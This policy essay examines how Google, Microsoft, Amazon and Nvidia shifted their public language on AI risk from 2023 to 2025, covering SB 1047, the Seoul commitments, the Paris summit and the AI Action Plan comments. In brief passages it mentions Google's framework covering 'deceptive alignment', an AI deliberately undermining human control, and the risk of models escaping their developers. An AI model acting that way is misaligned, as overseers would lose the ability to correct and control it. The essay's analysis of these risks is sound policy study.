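The amended bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His main complaint in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of the risk they posed. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the strict rules would apply to a large model even when people used it for the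 most basic tasks.

These objections imply different laws. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a better law would cover more developers, which the industry did not want. If the danger depends on how people use a model, the law should focus on uses, as the trade groups had argued. But a developer cannot know every future use of a general-purpose model, and several of the critical harms would come from people using it in ways that no regulator had approved.

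Newsom rejected two other opponents' arguments. He said that the state could not afford to wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that California did have a role in regulating AI risks to national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. Obsolete still concluded that he had caved to political and industry pressure. That may be true, and he did mention that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But politicians in his own party also pressured him, including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House.

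After Newsom vetoed the bill, Google thanked him and said it looked forward to working with his "responsible AI initiative" and the federal government on "appropriate safeguards", according to a statement quoted in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

### The promises made in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the day the California Senate first passed SB 1047, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Sixteen companies signed, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon but not Nvidia. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks and to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

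This promise was in one way stricter than SB 1047, which prohibited releasing a model that was too dangerous but not developing it. The assembly committee said that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. The main difference was that the Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds and decide whether it had crossed them, while SB 1047 gave the final say to a court, which could decide that the company's care had been inadequate.

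| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Promised | Required | Required |
| Release of a model that is too dangerous | Company promises not to | Illegal | No direct ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Not specified | Required | Not required |
| Regular outside audits | Not required | Yearly from 2026 | Not required |
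| Checks on cloud customers | None | Required | None |
| Legal penalty | None | Civil penalties, damages and court orders | Civil penalties |

### Did they object to the drafting or to being bound?

A charitable interpretation is that the companies still held their 2023 views and were rejecting a badly drafted state bill. The drafting did have problems. An early version exempted developers from most of the duties if they could show, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22. The committee agreed that the provision was confusing and removed it in June. It also narrowed the shutdown rule after complaints that developers could not switch off copies of a model that other people controlled.

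It can also be reasonable to prefer a voluntary promise to a law, because a developer may misjudge an unfamiliar danger despite an honest effort, and a court may find the mistake obvious after a disaster. SIIA and CTA's *SB 1047 Veto Letter* (2024), from two technology trade associations, argued that the science of measuring AI risk was still in its infancy and that the federal AI Safety Institute should develop standards first. Some academics with no large AI company to defend also opposed the bill.

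The less charitable interpretation is that the companies accepted talk of catastrophe only while it created no obligations for them. The best evidence for this is the response to Wiener's concessions, because opponents who mainly disliked the drafting should have become less hostile as it improved. Anthropic had asked for extensive changes, got many of them, and moved to cautious support despite some remaining doubts. Google did not change its position. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies also remained opposed, telling legislators in a *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill.

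The same document offered the White House commitments as an alternative, arguing that the country needed a national approach and that many of the Chamber's members had signed them for that reason. It thus used the voluntary promises of 2023 to argue against a binding law on much the same subject. Two weeks later, in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024), the coalition agreed that efforts to regulate AI safety were "critical". It then attacked the bill's liability rules, customer checks and shutdown requirements, the parts that turned good intentions into an enforceable duty.

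The preference for federal rules is harder to judge. Microsoft had asked for a federal regulator in 2023, so its preference in 2024 was at least consistent. A national law would also spare companies from following fifty different state laws. But the federal measures the trade groups praised were mostly voluntary, and the AI Safety Institute had no power to stop a release. As Lovely pointed out, the groups failed to mention that Republicans had promised to reverse President Biden's executive order on AI, which the forthcoming standards depended on. Wiener said he too would have preferred one strong federal law but did not expect Congress to pass it.

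The drafting explanation therefore works reasonably well for Microsoft, which stayed neutral and had a better-known plan of its own, but less well for Google. There is too little evidence to apply either explanation to Amazon or Nvidia. Even Google's opposition does not show that Hassabis or anyone else there had stopped believing in extinction risk, because someone can fear a danger and still not want a California court to decide whether their company has been careful enough.

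### What SB 53 adds

After the veto, Newsom convened experts to propose a framework for regulating frontier models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, disclose information about their models and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects employees who report safety violations, but omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, customer checks and special liability for catastrophic harm.

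If the four companies had objected only to SB 1047's drafting, they should have found SB 53 much easier to support. None of them appears to have campaigned against SB 53 in its own name, as Google had against SB 1047, but none became a prominent supporter, while Anthropic endorsed it. Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, which had both fought SB 1047, also lobbied against SB 53, even though Google, Microsoft and Amazon had already promised in Seoul to do what the bill mainly required.

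The companies' quiet acceptance of SB 53 is weak evidence against the most cynical view. The law carries real penalties, but publishing a safety framework is a small burden for a company that has already written one, and by September 2025 the industry also had some hope that federal preemption would override state laws like this one. The companies' response to a law that could stop a release would have been a better test of that view.

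### What the dates rule out

The opposition to SB 1047 began months before Trump's victory in November 2024. Business groups argued in the California Chamber of Commerce's *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter in Opposition to CA SB 1047* (2024), dated 26 March, that AI safety was a federal matter. Google had written to lawmakers by 12 August. The Biden administration was still asking for safety promises at the time, so the companies were not adopting a new government's language when they resisted binding rules on catastrophic risk. They might have been preparing for a Trump victory, but that would have been a poor reason to prefer federal safety rules, since Republicans were promising to roll them back.

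Critics also warned that the bill would hand the American lead in AI to China. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if it passed, foreign open-source models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Critics were making this competitiveness argument before the election and five months before the release of DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that people often credit with making it popular. Google's quoted complaint, however, was about California's standing as a place to do business and did not mention China.

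Pichai called for AI regulation in general terms in 2023, but Google had not then faced an American bill with duties and penalties like those in SB 1047. It may already have been just as unwilling to accept such rules, so the dates do not show that it had become less willing to accept regulation since 2023.

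## What changed in the language of early 2025, up to the Paris summit?

In the first six weeks of 2025, senior people at Microsoft and Google published three texts that sound quite different from what the two companies were saying in 2023. All the writers had spoken publicly about AI's dangers before, so we can see what each kept and left out.

### Smith's essay on American AI

Microsoft published Brad Smith's *The golden opportunity for American AI* on 3 January 2025, which GeekWire pointed out was the first day of the new Congress and about two weeks before Trump returned to office. Smith compared AI with ironworking, electricity and computer chips, which had each raised productivity across whole economies. He asked the government for more funding for basic research, a national effort to teach people to use AI, and support for American companies selling it abroad. Microsoft expected to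 spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year, more than half of it in the United States.

In the essay, Smith presented China as a competitor for exports. He reasoned that a country that builds on one supplier's AI platform will probably stay with it, so the first supplier to arrive is likely to win. Huawei had already done this with telephone networks, helped by Chinese subsidies, and China was now offering developing countries cheap access to scarce chips. Smith concluded that the United States could win "the essential race with China" if it did not slow its companies with "heavy-handed regulations". He supported export controls on AI components, but wanted them to leave American companies free to supply friendly countries quickly.

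Smith's essay is a very pure example of the competitiveness framing, though the race it describes is for customers. Smith did not claim that a Chinese lead would make an AI catastrophe more likely, so the essay does not make the lead-as-safeguard argument. He admitted that AI would displace some jobs. He used the word "safety" once, in the phrase "digital safety", while explaining why American products were more trustworthy than Chinese ones.

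Smith had also been confident in 2023. In June of that year he told Euronews (2023) that AI needed "safety brakes" to keep it under human control, and that if people built them well, "we'll recognise that this is not an existential risk." In January 2025 he was just as confident, but he mentioned neither the brakes nor the licensing agency that Microsoft had proposed. The omission matters because his earlier reassurance had depended on those safeguards.

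Smith was plainly writing for the incoming government, and he repeatedly praised Trump's 2019 executive order on AI. Later that month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he described the order's main aims as research, workforce skills and open foreign markets (GZERO Media, 2025). The essay's three requests are almost the same, so he seems to have presented Microsoft's wishes as a continuation of Trump's policy. He can't have been reacting to DeepSeek's R1, which came out 17 days after the essay.

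### Google drops its weapons pledge

Google first published its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project. A section headed "AI applications we will not pursue" ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm, including weapons (Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025), and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms (The Star, *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons*, 2025).

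On 4 February 2025 Google replaced that section with three broad principles, "Bold Innovation", "Responsible Development and Deployment" and "Collaborative Progress, Together", and a promise to weigh benefits against risks and respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The Star credits the accompanying blog post, Google's *Responsible AI*, to James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, who had both signed the extinction statement.

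They gave a geopolitical reason for the revision. "There's a global competition taking place for AI leadership," they wrote, and they argued that democracies should lead it and work with companies that shared their values, with supporting national security as one of the aims. They did not mention weapons or tell readers that Google had dropped a pledge. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter to Google that the post came closest to acknowledging the change in a vague line about pursuing AI responsibly.

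The same post contains some of the clearest language about loss of control that Google had published by then. Hassabis and Manyika announced a new version of the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for testing its most capable models. The framework now covered "deceptive alignment", which they described as the risk of an autonomous system "deliberately undermining human control". Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) called deceptive models a theoretical problem, but Google had decided to prepare for it. Hassabis and Manyika also wrote that AGI was "coming into sharper focus" and that its implications for society were profound.

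So the post is poor evidence that the signers had stopped worrying about catastrophe. The weapons pledge was about what Google would build for its customers, not the risk to humanity that the extinction statement addressed. Someone could fear losing control of AI and still think that democratic armies should have it. But Google replaced a flat refusal with case-by-case judgement, citing competition as part of the reason. If competition can justify that, it could also justify relaxing other promises.

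Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) linked the revision to politics, noting that it came weeks after Sundar Pichai attended Trump's inauguration. The link is plausible but unproven. A company of Google's size would probably need more than the 15 days between the inauguration and the revision to rewrite its principles, but it had known the election result for three months.

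### What Pichai said in Paris

Pichai spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 February. His prepared remarks, published as *The AI Action Summit* (Pichai, 2025), were mostly about what AI could already do. He described AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and flood forecasts that covered more than 700 million people. He also talked about taking his father, who was in his eighties, for a ride in a driverless car.

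He then set out four conditions for realising these benefits. Countries needed companies that would invent AI tools and others that would adopt them. They also needed infrastructure, on which Google expected to spend much of its $75 billion capital investment that year. Workers needed training, and he cited an estimate that 7% of European jobs faced automation. The last condition was to develop AI boldly and responsibly, and he discussed risk as part of this condition.

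Pichai named inaccurate answers and misuse "like the creation of deep fakes" as dangers. He also listed the effect on work, the demand for energy and the digital divide between people with and without access to technology. He did not mention loss of control, biological weapons, cyberattacks or AGI. He used the word "safety" only once, about people escaping the Los Angeles wildfires. Google had published its new safety framework six days earlier, but Pichai did not mention it, even when he asked for a round of applause for Hassabis, who was in the audience.

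Pichai said that governments should address risks without holding back innovation, rely on existing laws and fill the gaps instead of writing "entirely new laws wholesale", and avoid having different rules in different countries. He also said they should invest in AI and use it themselves. This is compatible with his 2023 statement that AI was too important not to regulate, but he sounded much less eager for regulation.

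His remark about missing out came near the end. He said that every generation worries that new technology will make its children's lives worse, and is almost always wrong. He had learned mathematics with logarithmic tables and felt uncomfortable watching his children learn it on smartphones, but they had "turned out just fine". He urged the audience not to let "our own bias for the present" get in the way.

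In April 2023, Pichai told CBS that he was optimistic because so many people had begun to worry about AI early, but in Paris he treated worry as a habit that people ought to get over. The smartphone story is a fair answer to parents who fear that AI will change how children learn, but it doesn't answer fears about a biological weapon, because society would have no chance to get used to the result.

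A milder explanation is that the occasions differed. In 2023 an interviewer asked Pichai whether AI could destroy humanity, and nobody asked him that in Paris. His Paris audience included European politicians who were anxious about falling behind, and he cited Mario Draghi's report on Europe's productivity. But he could choose what to discuss in a prepared speech, and he chose to call missing out potentially the biggest risk of all.

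### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain called its 2023 meeting at Bletchley the AI Safety Summit, but France called the third in the series the AI Action Summit. GZERO Media (2025) attributed the change to a growing wish to balance innovation with regulation while European leaders reconsidered what their early AI laws had done to competitiveness. The agenda was also much wider. At Bletchley, governments had set out to understand the risks of frontier AI and develop policies for dealing with them. In Paris, participants from more than 100 countries discussed jobs, energy, culture, access to AI in poorer countries and AI built for the public interest.

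In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments warned of catastrophic harm and expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The Paris text, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), among others, contains nothing similar. Its signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" and praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul, but the only risk they specified was to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see. They said more about energy, and launched a project with the International Energy Agency to track how much AI uses.

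Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the Paris text, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* mentions reports that American officials disliked the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the British government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it said too little about global governance and the challenge AI posed to national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to tell exactly what the government disagreed with.

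Vice President JD Vance explained the American position on 11 February, the day after Pichai's speech. He began, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", according to Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), and said he had come to talk about opportunity. He promised that the United States would stay ahead in AI and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He wanted AI to be free of ideological bias and said it would never replace human beings. The Washington Times (2025) quotes his best-known line, that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

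The rest of the speech was less dismissive of danger than that line suggests. Vance added that he was not dismissing all concerns about safety (lmmx, 2025, *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*). He promised to keep American chips and AI away from hostile governments, which he accused of using AI for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. The threats he took seriously came from foreign states, and he did not discuss whether a model might escape its developers' control.

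The vice president was also suspicious of dominant companies that asked for safety rules. He said governments should ask whether such rules would benefit the public or the company. Microsoft had made this kind of request in 2023, when it proposed licences for the most capable models. After this speech, any company that revived the idea could expect him to question its motives.

Smith, Hassabis, Manyika and Pichai had all published or spoken before Vance did, so they were not repeating his words, but they could probably guess what he would say. The policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote in *Emergency blog post* that some of Vance's main themes, including the attack on overregulation and the emphasis on AI's benefits, were roughly what people had expected.

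The optimism extended beyond Americans. President Emmanuel Macron of France defended the need for rules, but he also advertised his country's nuclear power to companies looking for places to build data centres, with the slogan "Plug, baby, plug". OpenAI executives told Axios that in private meetings government leaders cared more about getting data centres than about safety. Pichai's speech was fairly ordinary in this setting, and some of its difference from his 2023 interviews must come from the event.

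### What Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia did that week

Microsoft sent a delegation to Paris led by Natasha Crampton, its head of responsible AI. In *Action on AI beyond the AI Action Summit*, written the following week, she noted that the meeting had a much broader focus than earlier ones, then turned to what governments and companies should do next. Microsoft also used the summit to announce its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which sets rules for dangerous capabilities. The rules cover CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and "advanced autonomy", and apply to threats to national security and to public safety on a large scale.

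Amazon published a similar framework that month. It described three capabilities that would require special safeguards:

- helping someone without expert knowledge to reliably make and use a CBRN weapon;
- helping a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them;
- replacing human researchers entirely in developing models that pose severe risks.

Amazon promised not to release a model that had reached one of these thresholds until tests showed that its safeguards were adequate. This was more specific about catastrophe than the public remarks of Amazon's leaders in 2023. But even the third threshold concerned misuse, because Amazon's stated worry was that automated research would speed up work on weapons and hacking. Amazon set no threshold for a model that resists human control.

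Nvidia moved in the same direction by joining the Seoul commitments, together with three smaller AI developers, as MLex (2025) reported on 7 February. The promise required little of Nvidia. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), which took effect that August, stated that the company was not developing any frontier models.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that the safety frameworks promised in Seoul were due by the Paris summit. Microsoft and Amazon were therefore meeting a deadline they had accepted nine months earlier, and their documents do not mean that they had suddenly become more worried. Still, no law required them to meet the deadline, and the new administration was unlikely to complain if they missed it. The Paris speeches alone give an incomplete picture, because several of the companies were publishing plans for managing the risks of mass-casualty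 weapons and dangerous autonomy at about the same time.

### Was the new emphasis a correction?

Supporters of the change thought earlier summits had been lopsided. Michael Richards (2025), who worked on technology policy at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's speech a much-needed shift after two meetings focused on safety. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of Europe's precautionary approach, which tends to restrict a technology before anyone has shown it is harmful.

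Their best argument is that delay also hurts people. Pichai told the Paris audience that Google and its partners would provide six million free screenings in India and Thailand for diabetic retinopathy, a preventable cause of blindness. If excessive caution held up a programme like that, some patients would lose their sight. Governments may give such losses too little weight because nobody would record them as the result of AI policy.

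That is a good reason to count the benefits, but it doesn't justify leaving out the worst risks. The governments at Bletchley began their declaration with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and listed health, food security and clean energy among them. Richards is more accurate about their work programme, which dealt almost entirely with frontier risks. Even so, Pichai's most persuasive examples, such as eye screening and flood forecasts, don't depend on the kind of model that worried people at Bletchley. California's SB 1047, which covered only the most expensive models, would not have applied to them. The argument works better against rules that cover every use of AI.

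Critics thought the summit had wasted its chance. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, said the science showed major risks on a timescale that required world leaders to take them much more seriously. Shortly before the summit, nearly 100 experts had published a scientific report on how general-purpose AI might contribute to catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The leaders had this evidence, but their declaration mentioned neither danger.

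Anthropic called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". It said governments had paid too little attention to keeping democracies ahead in AI, including by controlling the supply of AI chips. It also said they had neglected security risks, such as AI's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the dangers of autonomous systems, and were unprepared for the effect on jobs. Anthropic expected AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. It wanted governments to require by law that companies' safety plans be transparent, and to help outsiders measure the dangers.

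Anthropic's first complaint sounds much like the passage about democracies in Google's blog post. Anthropic did not object to treating AI as an international contest, but complained that the summit had ignored the dangers that made the contest important. It also sells AI, and tighter chip controls would hinder its Chinese competitors, so it had a commercial interest in its statement. But the enforceable transparency it requested would have applied to its own safety plan as well.

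### The same speaker a year later

Pichai spoke at the next summit in the series, renamed again as the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI* (Pichai, 2026) repeats much of the Paris speech, including AlphaFold, his father's driverless ride and the hope that the digital divide would not become an "AI divide". In Paris he had announced a partnership with a French cancer institute, and now he described weather forecasts for Indian farmers and a $15 billion investment in India.

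He dropped the line about missing out and the argument that each generation worries needlessly. He also sounded slightly friendlier to regulation. In Paris he had warned against writing new laws wholesale, while in New Delhi he said that governments had a vital role as regulators, "setting important rules of the road and addressing key risks". He did not name those risks. His remarks on responsibility covered access to AI, changes in the job market and tools for checking whether a picture is genuine. He again left out loss of control and weapons.

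Two speeches are a small sample, and both were for hosts who wanted investment, but they suggest that Pichai's summit language had settled by February 2025 and changed little over the next year. It did not closely follow Google's own account of the technology. In its report on responsible AI, Google (2026) focused on "agentic and frontier risks", meaning the dangers of AI that acts on its own and of the most capable models. Pichai also mentioned AI agents in New Delhi, but as partners for scientists.

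## What did the companies ask for in their AI Action Plan comments?

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued its request for information (RFI) on AI strategy on 6 February 2025, four days before Pichai spoke in Paris, and took comments until 15 March. NITRD, a federal research office, posted 10,068 comments on its page *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*.

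The officials asked how to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and how to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding back private companies, so a company that wrote mostly about American leadership was partly just answering the question. The dangers a company raised anyway, and what it wanted the government to do about them, are more informative.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, used AI to sort the comments for *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). It attributed about 93% to individuals, most of whom wrote a few hostile lines, usually about AI and copyright. The 721 from organisations were more likely to contain policy ideas. Of the 4,784 recommendations the institute extracted, 605 concerned gathering evidence of AI's risks, for example through standard tests for dangerous capabilities. Compared with other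 organisations, frontier model developers tended to avoid that subject and write about infrastructure, deregulation and relations with other countries.

### Google's twelve pages

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), dated 13 March, welcomed the goal of AI dominance and repeated Vance's call in Paris to "catch lightning in a bottle". It argued that AI policymaking had for too long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks", often ignoring the harm misguided regulation does to innovation, competitiveness and science. It said this was beginning to change under the new administration.

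Google told the government that it worried too much about AI risk, more plainly than any of the four companies had told a government before. But Google was complaining about policy, and did not say that the dangers were smaller than people had thought. It also did not cite any test results that might have reassured it, which counts slightly against the theory that new evidence changed the company's mind.

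Most of Google's requests were about building and selling AI. It called a possible shortage of new electricity the "core constraint" on AI infrastructure in the near term, and cited a projection that AI data centres worldwide would need nearly 40 gigawatts more power in 2026 than in 2024. It asked for faster permits and more transmission lines. It also asked the government to protect fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission, so that developers could keep training models on public material. It supported the aims of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule, which limited chip exports by country, but said the rule disproportionately burdened American cloud companies.

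Google framed its comments around global competition, but it mentioned China only in a passage about patents, where it noted that Chinese holders had received over 30% more American patents in the past year. The obstacles it described in most detail were American state laws, foreign regulations and a shortage of electricity.

Google asked the administration to support federal preemption of state laws "that affect frontier AI models". California's SB 1047 would have been such a law. Google wanted a national framework focused on national security instead, but did not say whether developers would have to follow it. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, concluded that Google could accept federal rules for specific uses of AI. That fits Google's remark that autocorrect and an AI system in an emergency room do not pose the same risks. But Google also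 said that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of the underlying models. Microsoft had proposed such a checkpoint in 2023.

Google was more specific about liability. It argued that whoever has the most control over a step in making or using AI should be responsible for that step, and that developers should not be responsible when customers or users misuse a model. This is reasonable for many products, because a developer often cannot see what a bank or a hospital does with its model. It is much less convincing for catastrophic misuse. Whether a model will help a stranger grow a dangerous virus depends heavily on the developer's training and safeguards, so by Google's own principle the developer should bear some of the responsibility.

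### The risks Google kept

In the last part of its reply, Google asked the government to do more about the most dangerous models. It wanted the government to identify capabilities that could threaten national security, and to maintain its own ability to test frontier models where it has special expertise, including on cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to help create voluntary tests for major AI risks and research protections such as making models harder to tamper with. It also asked for NIST to develop guidelines for "responsible scaling", the practice of strengthening safeguards as models become more capable.

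Google gave "progress toward Artificial General Intelligence" as one reason for this work. It also wanted the United States and its allies to agree on risk thresholds, an idea it had accepted in Seoul. So Google still believed that advanced AI could help people kill on a large scale, or at least that the possibility deserved federal money and staff.

Google's RFI reply did not mention loss of control, the risk that a model might escape its developers. The company had added that risk to its safety framework only five weeks earlier. The reply presented AGI as a reason to secure American leadership and national security. It narrowed catastrophic risk to dangers that the government's security agencies already handled, which were the ones this administration was most likely to care about.

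Google also proposed narrower testing than governments and companies had discussed at Bletchley. It wanted an international norm under which a developer works with its "home government" on testing and other countries accept the results, which it summed up as "test once, run everywhere". Companies would not have to repeat tests, and fewer foreign officials would see sensitive information. But other countries would have to rely on American tests that Google wanted to keep voluntary. If the US government tested badly, or a company declined to take part, those countries would have no second check.

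Google also published a short public summary of its reply. The summary kept the lightning in the bottle metaphor and the criticism of a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, but dropped AGI, CBRN weapons and the complaint about disproportionate attention to risk. It reduced the testing proposals to one sentence about developing protocols and benchmarks for "potential risks of frontier AI systems". It therefore left out both Google's harshest remark about safety policy and its most serious one about danger.

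### Microsoft and Amazon

*The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School study by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), gives the fullest account of the other replies. It quotes Microsoft as saying that people will adopt AI widely only if they trust the technology and trust organisations to use it successfully. Microsoft therefore called proper funding for NIST "vital". Like Google, it preferred sector-specific rules built on existing law. It also wanted American defence and intelligence agencies to use domestic AI models and prepare for threats from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

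PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* also lists requests from Microsoft, including a modern electricity grid, permits for data centres and access to government data for training. Microsoft also supported laws against deepfake fraud, which was consistent with Smith's statement in 2023 that deepfakes were his biggest concern about AI.

Neither account mentions the licensing agency or the safety brakes that Microsoft had proposed in 2023. Both accounts are selective, but most replies asked for less regulation, so a request for federal licences would have stood out, and it is hard to believe that both summaries would have left it out. Smith had also omitted both proposals from his January essay. Microsoft seems to have decided not to ask this administration for licensing, though Smith may still have thought it was a good idea.

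Microsoft's best-known position on exports came from a separate blog post. Meyer reports that Smith wanted more countries to have unrestricted access to American chips, but also wanted more resources to enforce the rule that the most advanced chips go only to data centres the government has certified as secure. This was meant to stop Chinese companies from renting powerful chips through small providers in Asia and the Middle East.

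Amazon wrote mainly about energy and government business. According to PYMNTS, it asked for simpler approval of nuclear power projects and transmission upgrades, more worker training, and international standards that would let the same AI product meet different countries' rules. It urged federal agencies to move from their old data centres to the cloud. Carvão and colleagues quote its argument that keeping the American lead in defence would take more investment in infrastructure for classified work, which Amazon already sells.

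Amazon had published thresholds for dangerous capabilities the month before it commented, but neither account reports that it told the White House about them. Carvão and colleagues quote Amazon's support for "appropriate risk-based governance practices" developed with federal agencies. Those practices could include testing for dangerous capabilities, or they could be much milder.

### Did Nvidia reply?

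It is unclear whether Nvidia sent its own comment. Neither Meyer nor PYMNTS mentions one in their surveys of the replies. Carvão and colleagues name Nvidia in their definition of "Big Tech", and Tesla is the only company they describe as not having replied, but Nvidia is not among the 16 large technology companies whose replies they read. Their computer classification doesn't settle the question either, because it would have put any comment from Nvidia under "Small Tech", along with those from every other technology company outside the 16.

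In January 2025, Nvidia publicly called the AI Diffusion export rule "misguided" and credited the first Trump administration's policies for America's strength in AI. The table below keeps this statement separate because it was not a reply to the RFI.

In the Microsoft and Amazon columns, "none reported" means neither PYMNTS nor Carvão and colleagues describe a specific request or remark on the subject.

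| Subject | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Named only in a passage on patents | Listed among four hostile states | None reported | No known reply |
| Catastrophic risk | CBRN and cyber dangers, but not loss of control | None reported | None reported | No known reply |
| Testing | Voluntary federal tests that other countries accept | More resources for NIST | Risk-based practices developed with agencies | No known reply |
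| State laws | Preempt those affecting frontier models | None reported | Favoured preemption, according to Carvão and colleagues | No known reply |
| Exports | Lighter rules for cloud companies, better enforcement | More countries with free access, certified data centres (Smith's blog post) | None reported | Opposed the AI Diffusion rule (January statement) |
| Energy | Faster permits, more transmission lines | Modern grid, permits for data centres | Nuclear power, transmission upgrades | No known reply |

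Axios (2025) noticed the same themes across the industry's replies, including preemption, "balanced" export controls, permissive copyright rules and more infrastructure. The four companies' requests were therefore fairly typical. Anthropic's reply is an example of what a more worried company might have written.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic shared much of the others' outlook. It wanted the United States to stay ahead, asked for faster federal purchasing of AI, and thought that American AI developers alone would need 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2027. But it told the White House that AI systems might rival Nobel laureates in reasoning ability as early as late 2026, which would have left the government less than two years to prepare.

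The clearest difference was over testing, which Google wanted to be voluntary. Anthropic said that if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical risks to national security, developers like itself "should be required to test their systems for these risks". Anthropic also asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, which was losing staff in mass firings, and to help frontier labs protect their models from theft. Carvão and colleagues quote its warning that the theft of a single frontier model could "collapse the export control regime", since denying a rival the chips to train a model does little good if the rival can steal one.

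Anthropic and the other companies also disagreed about chips. Anthropic wanted to end an exemption for the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier limits. It also wanted the government to sign agreements with countries where smuggling was likely. Google and Microsoft mainly wanted to make it easier to sell American computing abroad.

Anthropic also made its case in the language of national security, and it had little choice if it wanted this administration to listen. The language a company used in March 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how worried it was, and what it asked for is a better one. By that measure Google was somewhere in the middle, because it wanted the government to look for catastrophic capabilities but did not want to give it the power to make companies cooperate.

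Meyer points out that OpenAI had been calling loudly for AI legislation a year or two earlier. In its reply, it asked instead for a voluntary federal framework that would override state laws. Companies would let the government test their models and get help with security threats in return. The shift toward asking for less regulation therefore extended beyond Google and Microsoft.

### What the Harvard study can and cannot show

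Carvão and colleagues found industry advocacy for safety "largely absent", with Anthropic as a notable exception. Their study is the most detailed comparison of the replies.

The researchers read 45 replies closely, including those of the 16 large technology companies. They also had a language model sort the full set. It discarded 485 comments as off-topic, unserious or too vague, which left 9,583. For each of these it chose up to two labels from a list of six worldviews:

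- accelerationists, who want speed and little regulation;
- responsible AI advocates, concerned with fairness and accountability;
- open AI innovators, who favour models that anyone can download and change;
- safety advocates, concerned with long-term and catastrophic risks;
- supporters of public interest AI, who stress rights and equal access;
- national security hawks, who see AI as a strategic asset.

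The team first tried two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which agreed on worldviews about 85% of the time. The team chose Gemini because it was much cheaper, then added more rules to the instructions to reduce errors. They report no second comparison, so the 85% figure doesn't measure how reliable the final version was.

Under one rule in the final instructions, if a comment emphasised American AI leadership in the context of international competition, strategic advantage or the national interest, the model had to "classify it as National Security Hawk". The rule covered talk of a global AI race, technological dominance or export controls. This is a serious problem because the government had asked how to keep America dominant, and a company could hardly give a polite answer without triggering the rule. Smith's January essay would also have counted as hawkish, although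 it was mostly about trade.

The rule also took up one of the two labels, so a company that wrote about American leadership, deregulation and catastrophic risk would probably have been labeled a hawk and an accelerationist, but not a safety advocate. The suggested vocabulary included "containment" as a typical phrase of both safety advocates and hawks, though safety advocates mean containing an AI system and hawks usually mean containing a rival country.

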